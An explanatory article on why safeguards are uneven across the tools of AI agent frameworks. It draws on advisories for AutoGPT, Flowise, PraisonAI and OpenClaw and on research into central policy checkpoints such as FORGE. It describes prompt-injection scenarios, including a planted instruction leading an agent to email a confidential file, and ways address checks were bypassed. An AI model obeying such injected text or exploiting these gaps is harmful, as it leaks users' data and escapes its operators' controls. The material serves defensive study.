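# Uneven safeguards across the tools of an AI agent framework

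## Agents, tools and the places where a safeguard can sit

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. It acts through an agent framework, which is software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. A tool is a function the framework can run at the model's request, such as one that fetches a web page, edits a file or runs a command in the shell (the program that accepts typed commands). Tools can read private files and send data to strangers, so developers add technical safeguards to limit what a tool call can do. A safeguard might be a check on the input, a permission rule, a network filter or a sandbox, which is a boundary that the operating system or a container enforces around a running program.

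Safeguards are often uneven within a single framework. A file editor may be restricted to one folder while a document converter installed beside it can open any file on the machine. How much the editor's restriction helps then depends on what else can reach the same files, and working that out requires knowing where in the software each safeguard sits.

### One tool call from start to finish

A user might ask an agent to summarise a page on a museum's website. The framework has already given the model a description of each tool, including a schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The model responds with a structured request containing the name of a page-fetching tool, the page's address as the argument and an identifier for the call. No tool has run at this point, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a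 guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models.

The framework's dispatcher then parses the request, finds the function with the matching name and calls it with the model's arguments. The tool's code runs with whatever access to files and networks its process has. It connects to the museum's site, follows any redirects and extracts the text. The framework attaches the call's identifier to this output and adds it to the conversation, and the model continues, perhaps with another request. The framework returns errors the same way. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, if a required argument is missing, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before giving up. A safeguard that refuses a call and reports the refusal as an error may therefore only prompt another attempt, with different arguments or through a different tool.

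The model receives a tool's schema and results but not its code, so it cannot directly determine which tools check their inputs. Tools also run in different places. Developers run their own functions and the shell and file-editing tools for which Anthropic publishes schemas. Anthropic runs web fetch, web search and code-execution tools on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives information about those calls only after they have finished. One agent can have both a hosted web fetcher and one built by the developer, with a different organisation responsible for the safety of each.

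### Why the arguments need checking

In an agent, a model writes the function arguments that a programmer would control in an ordinary program, and it does so after reading text by strangers. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call it indirect when the text arrives inside external content such as an email, a code repository or the result of an earlier tool call. A hidden line in the museum's page could direct the model to another address, and the agent's next request would then go where the writer of that line chose.

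Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, which engineers solved by making the database keep instructions and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have such a fix. One of the article's examples is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it. The model receives the system's instructions and the CV as one piece of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from it, and nothing in that process separates the two. Training and careful formatting can make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out, so David C wants designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, and to rely on safeguards that don't depend on a language model.

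A flaw in Kiro Web, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud division AWS, could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's hosted development environment, according to an advisory that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, carried in November 2026. The attack relied on the agent repeating crafted content back to the user. AWS has fixed the flaw, and the advisory records no exploitation. The flaw arose only when the agent ran on particular models, which suggests that the software lacked a check and that the other models' behaviour had been preventing the attack instead.

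Once a tool passes on unchecked arguments, older and well-understood flaws come into play. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of them.

Server-side request forgery, or SSRF, means making a program send requests to internal addresses it should not reach. MITRE's *CWE-918* describes a server that fetches whatever address it receives without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. For example, someone outside an office might give its page-summarising tool the address of the printer's status page, which they cannot open themselves, and receive a summary of that page.

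Path traversal uses a crafted file path to reach files outside the folder a tool should stay in. For example, a tool for reading recipes might receive a path that leads out of the recipe folder and return a staff holiday rota stored in another folder. MITRE lists both path traversal (*CWE-22*) and SSRF as "often prevalent" in AI products.

Command injection occurs when a program passes input to the system shell and part of that input runs as a command. For example, a tool might resize photographs by inserting the file's name into a shell command. If the name contains a second command, the tool might resize the photograph and also print today's date. MITRE's *CWE-77* distinguishes this from software that lets a user supply an entire command, which it suggests treating as a question of authorisation. An agent's shell tool is in the second category because its purpose is to run commands. Cleaning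 up its input does not determine who may run which commands, or where.

### Who supplies the tools

Framework developers write some tools and leave the rest to others. A plugin is a package that adds tools to a particular framework. The framework's maker, another company or a hobbyist may write it. The user or an administrator decides to install it, and it commonly runs inside the framework's process, with the framework's access to files and networks.

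An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, the open standard that Anthropic launched in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Any application that supports the protocol can use the server. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that contains the model is the host, and it creates a separate client for each server. A server may run on the user's machine or as a remote service operated by its author or another company. The host controls which connections are permitted, and the specification divides the remaining security duties between servers and clients.

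A tool registry is the list or marketplace from which a framework or its users load tools. The official registry for MCP servers, still in preview, stores descriptions and pointers, while the code is on package sites such as npm and PyPI or runs on the developer's own server. The registry does not accept private servers, so a company that wants a list of its internal tools has to run its own. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but leaves security scanning to the package sites and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. A marketplace or whoever installs the tool must still decide whether it is safe enough to run.

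### Five places for a safeguard

Developers and administrators can put a safeguard in a tool's own code, in a wrapper that several tools share, in the framework's dispatcher, in the operating system or network, or at the point where tools are admitted to the registry.

A check in the tool's own code sits closest to the operation. A page fetcher can examine the address just before it connects, and again if the site redirects it. The check also works no matter who calls the tool, which matters for MCP servers. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that these servers are web APIs that accept requests from any client that can send them, whether or not an AI assistant is involved. But the tool receives an address with no record of who suggested it or what the agent read earlier, and its check doesn't protect other tools.

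To avoid repeating the same check in every tool, developers can move it into a wrapper, which is shared code that performs a risky operation, such as a web request, with checks added. A wrapper is as close to the operation as the tool's own code. It covers every tool that uses it, but not a tool that calls the ordinary networking library directly.

How much the shared code does also matters. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, had a shared function for validating web addresses. One of its text-splitting components called that function, then fetched the page with a general-purpose library that followed redirects. According to an April 2026 advisory listed in GCVE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a vulnerability database, the check applied only to the initial address, so a redirect could bypass it. When a shared function only validates addresses, every caller has to make its own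 fetching safe. A wrapper that also fetched the page and validated any redirects would have handled this for every component that used it.

The dispatcher handles every request the model makes for a tool that the framework runs. A check there can use the tool's name, the arguments, the conversation so far and the user's identity. For example, it could refuse a web request because the agent has just opened a confidential file, which is information the web fetcher cannot access. But the check cannot inspect what happens after the tool starts. A harmless-looking address may redirect, a file name may be a link to another file, and the argument to a shell tool may be a whole program. Tool descriptions don't help much either. MCP servers can attach annotations about how a tool behaves, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from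 a trusted server.

Some calls never reach the dispatcher. The dispatcher cannot stop a hosted tool that has already run, and another client may call a remote MCP server directly. Hiding a tool from the list does not prevent calls to it if the server still accepts them, as in one of PortSwigger's examples. Designers can close some of these routes in advance. When MCP added interactive interfaces, which let a user's click trigger a tool, Model Context Protocol (2026) specified that every such action goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call.

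Safeguards in the operating system and the network act on the operation itself, such as opening a file or connecting to an address. A sandbox or firewall applies to every program within its boundary, whichever tool started the program and however an attacker disguised the argument. Some coding agents run their shell commands in a sandbox for this reason. These safeguards do not check an operation's purpose, so they can permit an email to a thief as well as one to a colleague if both use the same mail service. A local boundary also does not contain a remote MCP server, which runs on another machine.

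MITRE rates the effectiveness of sandboxes against path traversal as "limited", because they may only shrink the part of the file system that an attacker can reach. Against SSRF, MITRE recommends a list of permitted destinations, enforced in the application's code or at the firewall. Such a list works for a tool that talks to three known services, but a general web fetcher has to visit pages nobody listed beforehand. MITRE's fallback for that case is a list of forbidden internal addresses, which attackers can often get around.

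Registry reviewers examine a tool before it runs. They can check who published it and, if the code is available, how it works, and a rejection protects everyone who relies on that registry. They cannot check the arguments the tool will later receive or the permissions users will grant it. They may not be able to read a remote server's code. The list of tools they review may not be final either, because the Model Context Protocol allows a server to change its list over time.

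Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states a related idea as a theorem. Chu divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers, from the model up to governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem assumes that layers have separate trust boundaries and that the attack stays within one layer, but many real attacks cross layers. It also covers only detection. A firewall that blocks internal addresses will stop a request that a prompt injection caused, even though it cannot detect the injection.

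### Uneven coverage, chosen and unnoticed

A safeguard's coverage is the set of tools, and routes to a resource, that it applies to. Coverage is uneven when several tools can reach the same resource and the safeguard applies to only some of them. Suppose a framework has a page reader and a research assistant that both fetch web pages, but only the page reader checks the address. The page reader would block a request for the office printer's status page, while the research assistant would fetch it.

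Developers sometimes make safeguards uneven on purpose. A team might leave a shell tool unrestricted because it runs in a disposable container with no network connection, and document that reason. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* also describes a deliberate limit. The maintainers remove malware and spam but not servers with security vulnerabilities, and they tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Even if this is a poor policy, a company that reads it knows that it has to do its own screening.

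The gap in LangChain looks like an oversight. The component called the validation function, so its developer evidently wanted to block access to internal addresses, and the advisory describes the redirect as a bypass of that check. Anyone who relied on the check had little reason to add another.

A reviewer often can't tell from the code whether a missing safeguard was a deliberate choice or an oversight. Dated design notes are better evidence. A note that names the tool, the absent safeguard and the reason, written before anyone reported a problem, suggests a deliberate choice. An explanation that first appears after the report is weaker evidence. A documented decision can still be wrong, and it can become outdated, for example when somebody moves the shell out of its disposable container, but the written reason gives the next reviewer an assumption to test.

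Developers and security reviewers disagree about where to put most of the effort. Some want every tool call to pass through one compulsory checkpoint, so that developers cannot forget to protect a new tool. Others want each tool to enforce its own limits, because the arguments take effect in the tool's code and callers may bypass the framework. A third group would protect the riskiest tools most, because time for security work is limited and a shell can do far more damage than a calculator. A fourth would rather screen tools at the registry to keep weak ones from reaching users.

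## How one tool ends up protected and the next one does not

Which of these approaches would help most depends on how the gaps arise. AutoGPT, Flowise and PraisonAI are open-source agent frameworks whose developers wrote code to prevent SSRF, yet each framework still had tools that could reach internal addresses. The advisories for these flaws (public notices, usually with an identifying CVE number) name the component that lacked a check and the release that added one. They rarely explain why a developer left the check out, so some of the causes given here are inferred.

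### AutoGPT: a shared wrapper and the blocks outside it

Users build AutoGPT agents by connecting tools called blocks. By late October 2024, somebody had reported server-side request forgery (SSRF) in 13 of these blocks. Twelve worked with GitHub, and the other extracted the content of a web page. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-10457* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, an untrusted person who controlled a block's inputs might have obtained credentials or reached internal services.

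The entry dates from 20 March 2025, but AutoGPT's developers had been working on the problem for months by then. GCVE's *CVE-2024-10457* (2025) shows that the bug-bounty platform huntr reserved the CVE number on 28 October 2024. AutoGPT's *agpt-platform-beta-v0.2.0*, the last platform release that OSV lists as affected, came out a few days later. AutoGPT's November release notes list a documentation update "for security ssrf". On 6 December, a code change from AutoGPT (2024) added "stricter URL validation for block requests", which looked up the IP address behind a hostname and compared it with a list of private networks.

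This validation belonged to a wrapper around *requests*, a popular Python library for fetching web pages. The dates suggest that the developers wrote the wrapper in response to the first report. NVD's *CVE-2024-10457* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, links to a code change but doesn't describe it.

The wrapper also had flaws. It originally used one library to read the hostname and another to send the request, and the two could extract different hostnames from a malformed address. The wrapper could then approve a public site while the request went to an internal one. AutoGPT fixed this in version 0.4.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-0454* (2025). The December change may have been the fix, since it put addresses into a standard form before checking them. Version 0.4.2 fixed another flaw, in how the wrapper filtered addresses in IPv6, the newer internet address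 format. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists that flaw as *CVE-2025-22603*.

A later flaw, CVE-2025-31490, arose because the wrapper looked up each hostname to check its address, and *requests* then looked it up again to connect. According to NVD, the address could change from public to internal between the two lookups. When it followed a redirect, the wrapper also forwarded login credentials intended for the original site to the new destination. AutoGPT (2025) fixed both problems in a release dated 26 March 2025, nearly three weeks before NVD received the entry.

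None of these repairs protected blocks that opened their own connections. AutoGPT's RSS block, which reads news feeds, used a different Python library to fetch any address it received, without filtering, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62615* (2026). A block for sending files to the chat service Discord also fetched addresses without filtering, using another library, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62616* (2026).

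GitHub reserved the CVE number for the RSS flaw on 16 October 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-62615* (2026), almost a year after huntr reserved the one for the first report. AutoGPT fixed both blocks in version 0.6.34, and the advisories came out on 4 February 2026.

In May 2026, another advisory covered a block that sends email. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33234* (2026) reports that the block connected to any mail server the user named without checking the server's address. OSV's *CVE-2026-33234* contrasts this with the protections that "every other block uses", which would make email the last exception. The block needed to call the wrapper's address check separately before connecting, because email uses a different protocol and the developer could not have just swapped a web library for the wrapper.

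Version 0.6.52 fixed the email block. The same release repaired the wrapper again, because its check did not recognise some internal addresses written in an alternative format, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-56663* (2026). So in 2026 the developers were still finding mistakes in the shared code as well as blocks that did not use it.

### Flowise: a wrapper that tools could ignore

Flowise is a drag-and-drop editor for building applications on language models. Its developers put their SSRF protection in one file, whose wrapper functions checked each address against a deny list of forbidden destinations that an administrator could set. They intended all outgoing web requests to pass through this file, according to OSV's *GHSA-qqvm-66q4-vf5c* (2026).

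At least four Flowise tools made requests through an ordinary HTTP client instead of the protected one: a web scraper, a toolkit for calling web services, a connector for MCP servers and a tool for the research-paper site arXiv. An administrator who had put the internal network on the deny list would reasonably have expected it to apply to the scraper, but the scraper's code never checked the list. The advisory for CVE-2026-43995, published on 16 April 2026, describes the protection as "opt-in rather than enforced". Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.0.

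OSV's *GHSA-2x8m-83vc-6wv4* (2026), from the same day, concerns the wrapper itself. By default, the wrapper had no deny list and allowed every request, including requests to the machine running Flowise. A tool that used the wrapper was therefore no safer than one that bypassed it, and coverage became uneven only when an administrator filled in the list. The wrapper also looked up each hostname twice, a mistake that AutoGPT had fixed a year earlier.

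An advisory about Custom Function, a feature that runs users' code inside a sandbox, came out a week later. Flowise applied the deny list to two popular HTTP libraries available in the sandbox. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41270* (2026), the sandbox also allowed the networking modules built into Node.js, the software that runs Flowise's code, which had no equivalent protection. Someone with an account could therefore write a function that reached the internal network despite the list.

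The advisory on the four tools describes them as a gap left by an earlier patch, which it identifies as the one in the wrapper advisory. But OSV lists 3.0.13 as the last version known to have either flaw and 3.1.0 as the fix for both, so users received the two repairs together. The reporter may have been examining code still in development, which would also explain why one advisory lists pinning (connecting only to the address already checked) among the wrapper's functions while the other describes a second lookup. Either way, the evidence that tools could bypass the wrapper is sound, but Flowise is a weaker example of a released patch that failed.

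The severity scores for the four-tool flaw also differ widely. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. The reporter's text gives 9.1 (critical) under version 3.1, while the published score is 5.3 (medium) under version 4.0. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, but the change of version does not explain most of the difference, since GitLab's *CVE-2026-43995* (2026) gives 6.4, also under version 3.1.

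The scores rest on different assumptions. The reporter assumed that an attacker needed no account and could seriously damage the confidentiality and integrity of data, while GitLab assumed that the attacker had a basic account and could do only limited damage to each. Each score could be right for some installations, because a public chatbot on a cloud server that holds valuable credentials is more exposed than an internal assistant behind a login.

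AutoGPT's RSS block had much the same defect as Flowise's scraper, and it scored 9.3 under version 4.0. A security team that prioritized repairs by published score alone would fix the AutoGPT defect immediately and might leave the Flowise one for months.

### PraisonAI: different checks in one package

PraisonAI is a Python framework for building agents. In April 2026, its web crawler did not check addresses, according to OSV's *GHSA-8f4v-xfm9-3244* (2026). It fetched any address the agent supplied and followed any redirects. If a particular library was not installed, the crawler fell back on another that could also open local files, which could expose private documents. PraisonAI included the crawler by default in its "researcher" profile, a ready-made set of tools, so users could get it without selecting it. Version 1.5.128 fixed the flaw.

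The spider tools, a separate set of scraping tools in the same package, did have a guard. It blocked internal addresses written as numbers but never looked up hostnames, so a name that led to an internal machine would pass. The developers had already repaired the guard once, after CVE-2026-47390, so that it recognised more ways of writing a numerical address, but they had not changed how it handled names. GitLab's *GHSA-vxgj-xg5c-p4h7* (18 June 2026) points out that a comment in the code described the guard as blocking names that lead to internal addresses. A developer who relied on that comment would have thought the check complete. Another feature, which fetches pages mentioned with a special tag, called the same guard and had the same weakness.

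The spider tools also had the redirect gap found in LangChain's text splitter, because the library they used followed redirects by default. Three other functions called the scraper and were exposed to the same problem, according to GitLab's *GHSA-6h9p-93hq-q7h6* (2026). PraisonAI fixed both flaws in version 1.6.59.

A file tool in the same package looked up each hostname and checked every resulting address before fetching anything. GitLab's advisory on the guard calls this the correct pattern. The developers therefore had a working example of the missing check in their own code. They also had the April advisory on the crawler, which recommended looking up hostnames and rechecking redirects. The spider tools did neither until the June fix.

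The sample code in the April recommendation looked up a hostname to check it, then let the web client look it up again, the same arrangement that had failed in AutoGPT. Address checks are easy to get slightly wrong, and a framework with several separate versions of the same check has more places for such mistakes.

### The causes behind the gaps

The best-documented cause is a wrapper that developers can choose not to use. Flowise's advisory identifies this cause directly. For AutoGPT, the evidence comes from blocks that made their own connections and from the guide *Build your own Blocks*. AutoGPT loads every Python file in its blocks folder at startup, apart from tests and package-initialisation files, so new blocks don't need to be registered. The guide's main example imports the ordinary *requests* library, although only to handle errors. A block can therefore work without the wrapper,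 and its author has to know that the wrapper exists and remember to use it. The person who reported the Flowise vulnerability recommended several measures, including a lint rule, an automatic check on source code, to forbid direct use of the raw clients.

Developers also tied protection to particular libraries, although any library that could open a connection posed the same danger. Flowise's sandbox guarded two libraries and left the built-in modules open. AutoGPT's wrapper handled web requests, but the email block connected by other means. A rule banning the usual web clients would have caught the RSS block but probably not the email block, because few people would think to ban a mail library. The person who reported the Flowise problem also suggested filtering outgoing traffic at the network, which would apply whatever library a tool used.

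Some fixes cover only the fault that somebody reported. The clearest case is PraisonAI's first repair to its guard, which added number formats but did not address hostnames, according to GitLab's advisory. AutoGPT's developers initially went further. The report named 13 blocks, and they built protection that any block could use. But they evidently did not search the remaining blocks for direct connections thoroughly, if at all. A plausible explanation is that a report usually comes with a demonstration, and a developer under time pressure stops when the demonstration no longer works. The advisories cannot confirm this because they describe only the code.

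The AutoGPT advisories do not establish whether the unprotected tools were added before or after the wrapper. Automatic loading makes it easy to add tools later, but NVD's *CVE-2026-33234* lists the email flaw in versions from 0.1.0 onwards, which suggests that the email block was older than the wrapper and nobody converted it. For the RSS and Discord blocks, OSV marks all earlier versions as affected because the commit that introduced the flaw is unknown, so the list doesn't show when those blocks were added. The advisories for Flowise and PraisonAI don't settle the order either. If old tools are the main problem, someone has to review the existing tools as well as check new code.

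Separate authorship is another likely cause, but the evidence for it is only indirect. AutoGPT's RSS, Discord and email blocks used three different libraries, none of which was the library beneath the wrapper. Different authors may well have chosen them independently, but one author could have chosen all three. The advisories do not name who wrote the tools. This cause can be examined more closely in OpenClaw, an agent framework with separately written adapters for different chat channels.

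Permissive defaults differ from the other causes because somebody chose or at least accepted them. Flowise's developers allowed everything when the deny list was unset, perhaps for convenience, since many people run such software beside a local database or model and would find a strict default annoying. PraisonAI's developers put an unchecked crawler in a standard profile. The redirect flaw in the spider tools came from a third-party library's default that the developers did not override. An administrator who knows about the Flowise and PraisonAI defaults can correct them by setting the deny list and removing the crawler.

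### How common incomplete fixes are

These cases cannot show how often a fix leaves similar tools unprotected. When developers repair every affected tool at once, there is no second advisory, so a search of advisories misses the complete fixes. Popular projects also attract more people looking for flaws, which partly explains AutoGPT's long list of advisories.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, examined 529 publicly reported flaws in 77 open-source projects for building and running language-model software. Agent frameworks accounted for 41 of the flaws, across 12 projects. The researchers classed 81.5% of the 529 flaws as traditional, meaning they could occur in ordinary software. Path traversal was the largest group, with 121 flaws, and SSRF accounted for 23. Only one more flaw was categorized as prompt injection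 that leads to SSRF.

Wang and colleagues labelled each flaw's fix and whether the flaw had recurred or was closely related to others. Their headline findings cover where flaws occur, what causes them and how many running services they affect, but not how often repairs are incomplete. The study does support the narrower point that most flaws in this software are of kinds engineers already know how to prevent. That fits AutoGPT, Flowise and PraisonAI, where developers had the right idea but applied it to only some of the tools.

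Even a complete fix protects only the people who install it. Wang and colleagues checked 63,243 services on the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three other products, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services, so the percentage is weak evidence about the frameworks discussed here. But an organisation that still runs Flowise 3.0.13 has all the gaps that the April 2026 advisories describe, however thorough the repairs in 3.1.0 were.

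## The case for one checkpoint that every tool call must pass

AutoGPT and Flowise both had shared code for checking web addresses, but some of their tools didn't use it because nothing forced tool authors to. In a framework with dozens of tools and many contributors, somebody will eventually forget a check that is left to tool authors, so the framework should run the check itself before it runs any tool.

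The case for a single checkpoint is strongest for tools that nobody has written yet. A thorough review can find every unprotected tool today but may be out of date after the next contribution, while a checkpoint in the dispatcher applies to a new tool from its first call. The checkpoint can also refuse any tool that has no rule, so an author who forgets to write one will soon find out why the tool doesn't work. If the tool ran anyway, nobody would have a reason to check for the missing safeguard.

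In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the underlying principle, complete mediation, under which a system should check that every access to every object is authorized. They applied this to startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and noted that the system needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. They were wary of reusing an earlier decision to save time, since the permission might have changed. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate access, which people notice quickly.

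Popular agent frameworks don't follow these principles by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company's services. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but none checks whether a particular call is allowed with the values the model supplied unless a developer adds that check. A framework might therefore confirm that a refund request contains an amount and an account number in the right format, but not that the business has any reason to pay that account. LlamaIndex's multi-agent workflow already sends tool calls through a central dispatcher, so a compulsory check could be added there.

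### The OpenClaw advisories

The largest body of evidence for this view comes from OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that take instructions through chat apps and can use a computer's shell, files and browser. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories by the component at fault. The advisories were filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, but many of the paper's detailed examples use counts from a February snapshot of 190 advisories.

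| Component | What it does | February snapshot | Full set, to 15 April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Authenticates and connects the other components | 40 | 121 |
| Channel adapters | Receive messages from chat platforms | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Runs file, browser and command tools | 40 | 69 |
| Container | Confines tools in a sandbox | 17 | 39 |
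| Plugins and skills | Add third-party capabilities | 7 | 28 |
| Context window | Holds the text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | Three separate categories in the study | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 190 | 470 |

Suwansathit and colleagues trace much of this to OpenClaw's practice of making trust decisions separately at each call site (each place in the code that requests an operation), with no component enforcing a rule across all of them. Three advisories, each of moderate or high severity, describe flaws that resulted. The code for outgoing messages and the code for agent tools both accepted any gateway address the caller supplied, and the gateway let any operator who could run commands also change the rules for approving them. Each decision might have been reasonable on its own, but together they opened a route from a tool call to running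 code on the host machine, and no single check covered the whole route. OpenClaw's developers have fixed all three flaws. The study recommends one policy boundary that checks who or what started a request and whether they may run that command with those parameters.

The channel adapters offer a simpler example. Each adapter connects OpenClaw to one chat platform and compares the sender of a message with an allowlist, the owner's list of people who may instruct the agent. Of the 35 adapter advisories in the February snapshot, 13 arose because an adapter matched the list against a name that users can change. Nextcloud Talk, for instance, gives each account a permanent identifier and a display name, and the adapter accepted either. Telegram has permanent numbers and optional usernames, which can pass from one person to another, and its adapter also accepted either. (Of the other 22 advisories,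 ten concerned adapters that did not properly verify that a message came from the platform, and twelve concerned leaked credentials or injected content.)

The platforms' documentation explains which identifiers are permanent. But Suwansathit and colleagues report that OpenClaw's contributors developed each adapter independently and had no shared code for deciding which identifier to trust. The researchers conclude that one shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented the vulnerabilities in all 13 advisories.

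Whether a shared function would have been safer depends on how it was written. The Nextcloud Talk code labelled a match on a name as a distinct kind of result, and an automated test confirmed that the Telegram adapter accepted usernames, so the developers had evidently allowed names on purpose, for convenience. They could have done the same in a shared function and exposed every platform, though they could then have repaired every platform with one correction.

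The function would also have to be compulsory, or it would have the same weakness as Flowise's wrapper. For this reason, Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a shared security interface that every new adapter must use. That interface would check incoming messages, however, not tool calls. A checkpoint for tool calls would have helped little against these 13 flaws, because OpenClaw would already have accepted an impostor's request as coming from a permitted person before it became a tool call. Complete mediation in an agent therefore needs at least two checks, one on who may give instructions and one on what the agent does with them.

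Some attacks involve no tool call. A malicious skill (a package of instructions for the agent) was disguised as a finance tool, and its instructions listed installing a program as a required first step for users. Anyone who followed the agent's advice would have run the program themselves, outside OpenClaw's controls.

### How a policy layer decides on a call

Several researchers built central checkpoints for tool calls in 2026. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a client inside the agent and a separate server. When the model requests a tool, the client holds the call and sends the server details of the request and of the agent's identity, role and session. The server checks these against an administrator's policies, which can cover the tool, its arguments, the destination address and earlier calls in the session. Some policies apply a fixed rule, while others leave the decision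 to a language model or a person. The client then runs or refuses the call based on the server's decision.

An administrator could use this to let an agent read customer records and send email, but require a person's approval for any email sent after the agent has opened a record. A developer can add the client with about ten lines of code, and one server can supervise agents on several machines. Luo and colleagues report no measurements of delay or of wrong decisions. Leaving decisions to a language model also brings back some of the uncertainty that a checkpoint should remove.

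Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built and measured a system called FORGE in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Its policies are rules written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. While the agent works, FORGE records each message, tool call and result, and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a prompt injection, and the agent opens a confidential file and tries to email the contents to an outside address. FORGE then handles the email in five steps:

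1. It suspends the email and identifies the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every recorded event that could have influenced that message.
3. It collects facts about the email, about the user or agent making the request, and about those earlier events.
4. It applies the rules. One of them denies an action that sends data outside, depends on untrusted text and also depends on sensitive data. Dependence carries through any number of steps, so an email based on a summary of an untrusted document counts as untrusted too.
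5. It blocks the email if any rule denies it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule does either, a default decision applies.

The same rule would allow an email that drew only on public documents. When FORGE blocks a call, it returns a reason to the agent, which can then try a permitted alternative.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. The agent already had a simple defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of results. With that defence alone, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. Adding FORGE lowered these figures to 0.9% and 62.5%, and a stricter policy lowered them to 0.6% and 33.2%.

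The rules seem to matter more here than the mechanism that enforces them. On a customer-service benchmark, the researchers translated an airline's written policies into Datalog, and average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gains were concentrated in tasks where FORGE had blocked something, which suggests that the explanations helped agents correct their mistakes. Airline policies define fairly precisely what an agent may do, but rules are harder to write in advance for an assistant that might receive any request.

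Delay is a minor problem by comparison. FORGE took a median of less than a millisecond per decision on the customer-service benchmark, although the average AgentDojo run lengthened from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport, a checkpoint from APort Technologies. The model itself typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, according to *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026).

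Uppala also tested the simpler alternative of telling the model which tools it may use. Three models had to choose a tool in 200 tasks designed to elicit a forbidden choice. Even with a list of permitted tools in the prompt, they chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Uppala's proxy, which sits between the agent and its MCP servers, removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, so the rate was zero by design. The proxy checks permission again when a call arrives, in case the model names a tool that was not on its list.

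### A flaw in the layer that everything shares

A flaw in a shared checkpoint can expose every tool that relies on it. AutoGPT and Flowise both had flaws in their shared wrappers, and OpenClaw's central gateway drew 121 of the 470 advisories in the full set, more than any other component. Seven were critical and 47 were high severity. Suwansathit and colleagues consider the gateway OpenClaw's riskiest component because an attacker who controls it can reach everything it connects. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, a principle they called least common mechanism.

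Supporters of a checkpoint can reply that, besides checking calls, the gateway runs a server, routes messages, queues commands and tracks connected machines, and that each of these jobs can introduce its own errors. The ranking also changed as researchers filed more advisories. In the February snapshot, the command policy had the most advisories, with 46, and the gateway had 40.

The command policy supports their argument less well. It mainly decides whether a shell command may run, so it is a checkpoint in the narrow sense. It still drew 77 advisories in the full set, so a narrow purpose evidently does not make a check reliable.

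Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. *Agenra* (2026) goes further by formally verifying the core of its policy monitor, which means proving mathematically that the core follows its specification. The proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, and the design requires that the monitor and the code that sends calls to it be protected from modification.

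Concentrating tests on one checkpoint can also help. Mellafe Zuvic built a checkpoint called ScopeGate, which compares the model's arguments with approved values and spending limits, and tested it against 48 hostile variations. One of them showed that an early version accepted an invalid number as a payment amount. The corrected version blocked all 48, and every tool behind it benefited from the one repair. If ten tools each had their own spending check, someone would have had to find and fix the mistake up to ten times.

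ScopeGate also refused none of ten legitimate calls, but that is a very small test. A checkpoint that wrongly refuses one legitimate call in ten on average would still refuse none of the ten about a third of the time.

A central layer can also fail. Uchibeke's system refuses calls when it cannot reach its policy service. This is the safe choice, but an outage could then stop all of an agent's tools. Administrators can configure the system to allow calls instead during development or migration, and it logs that choice.

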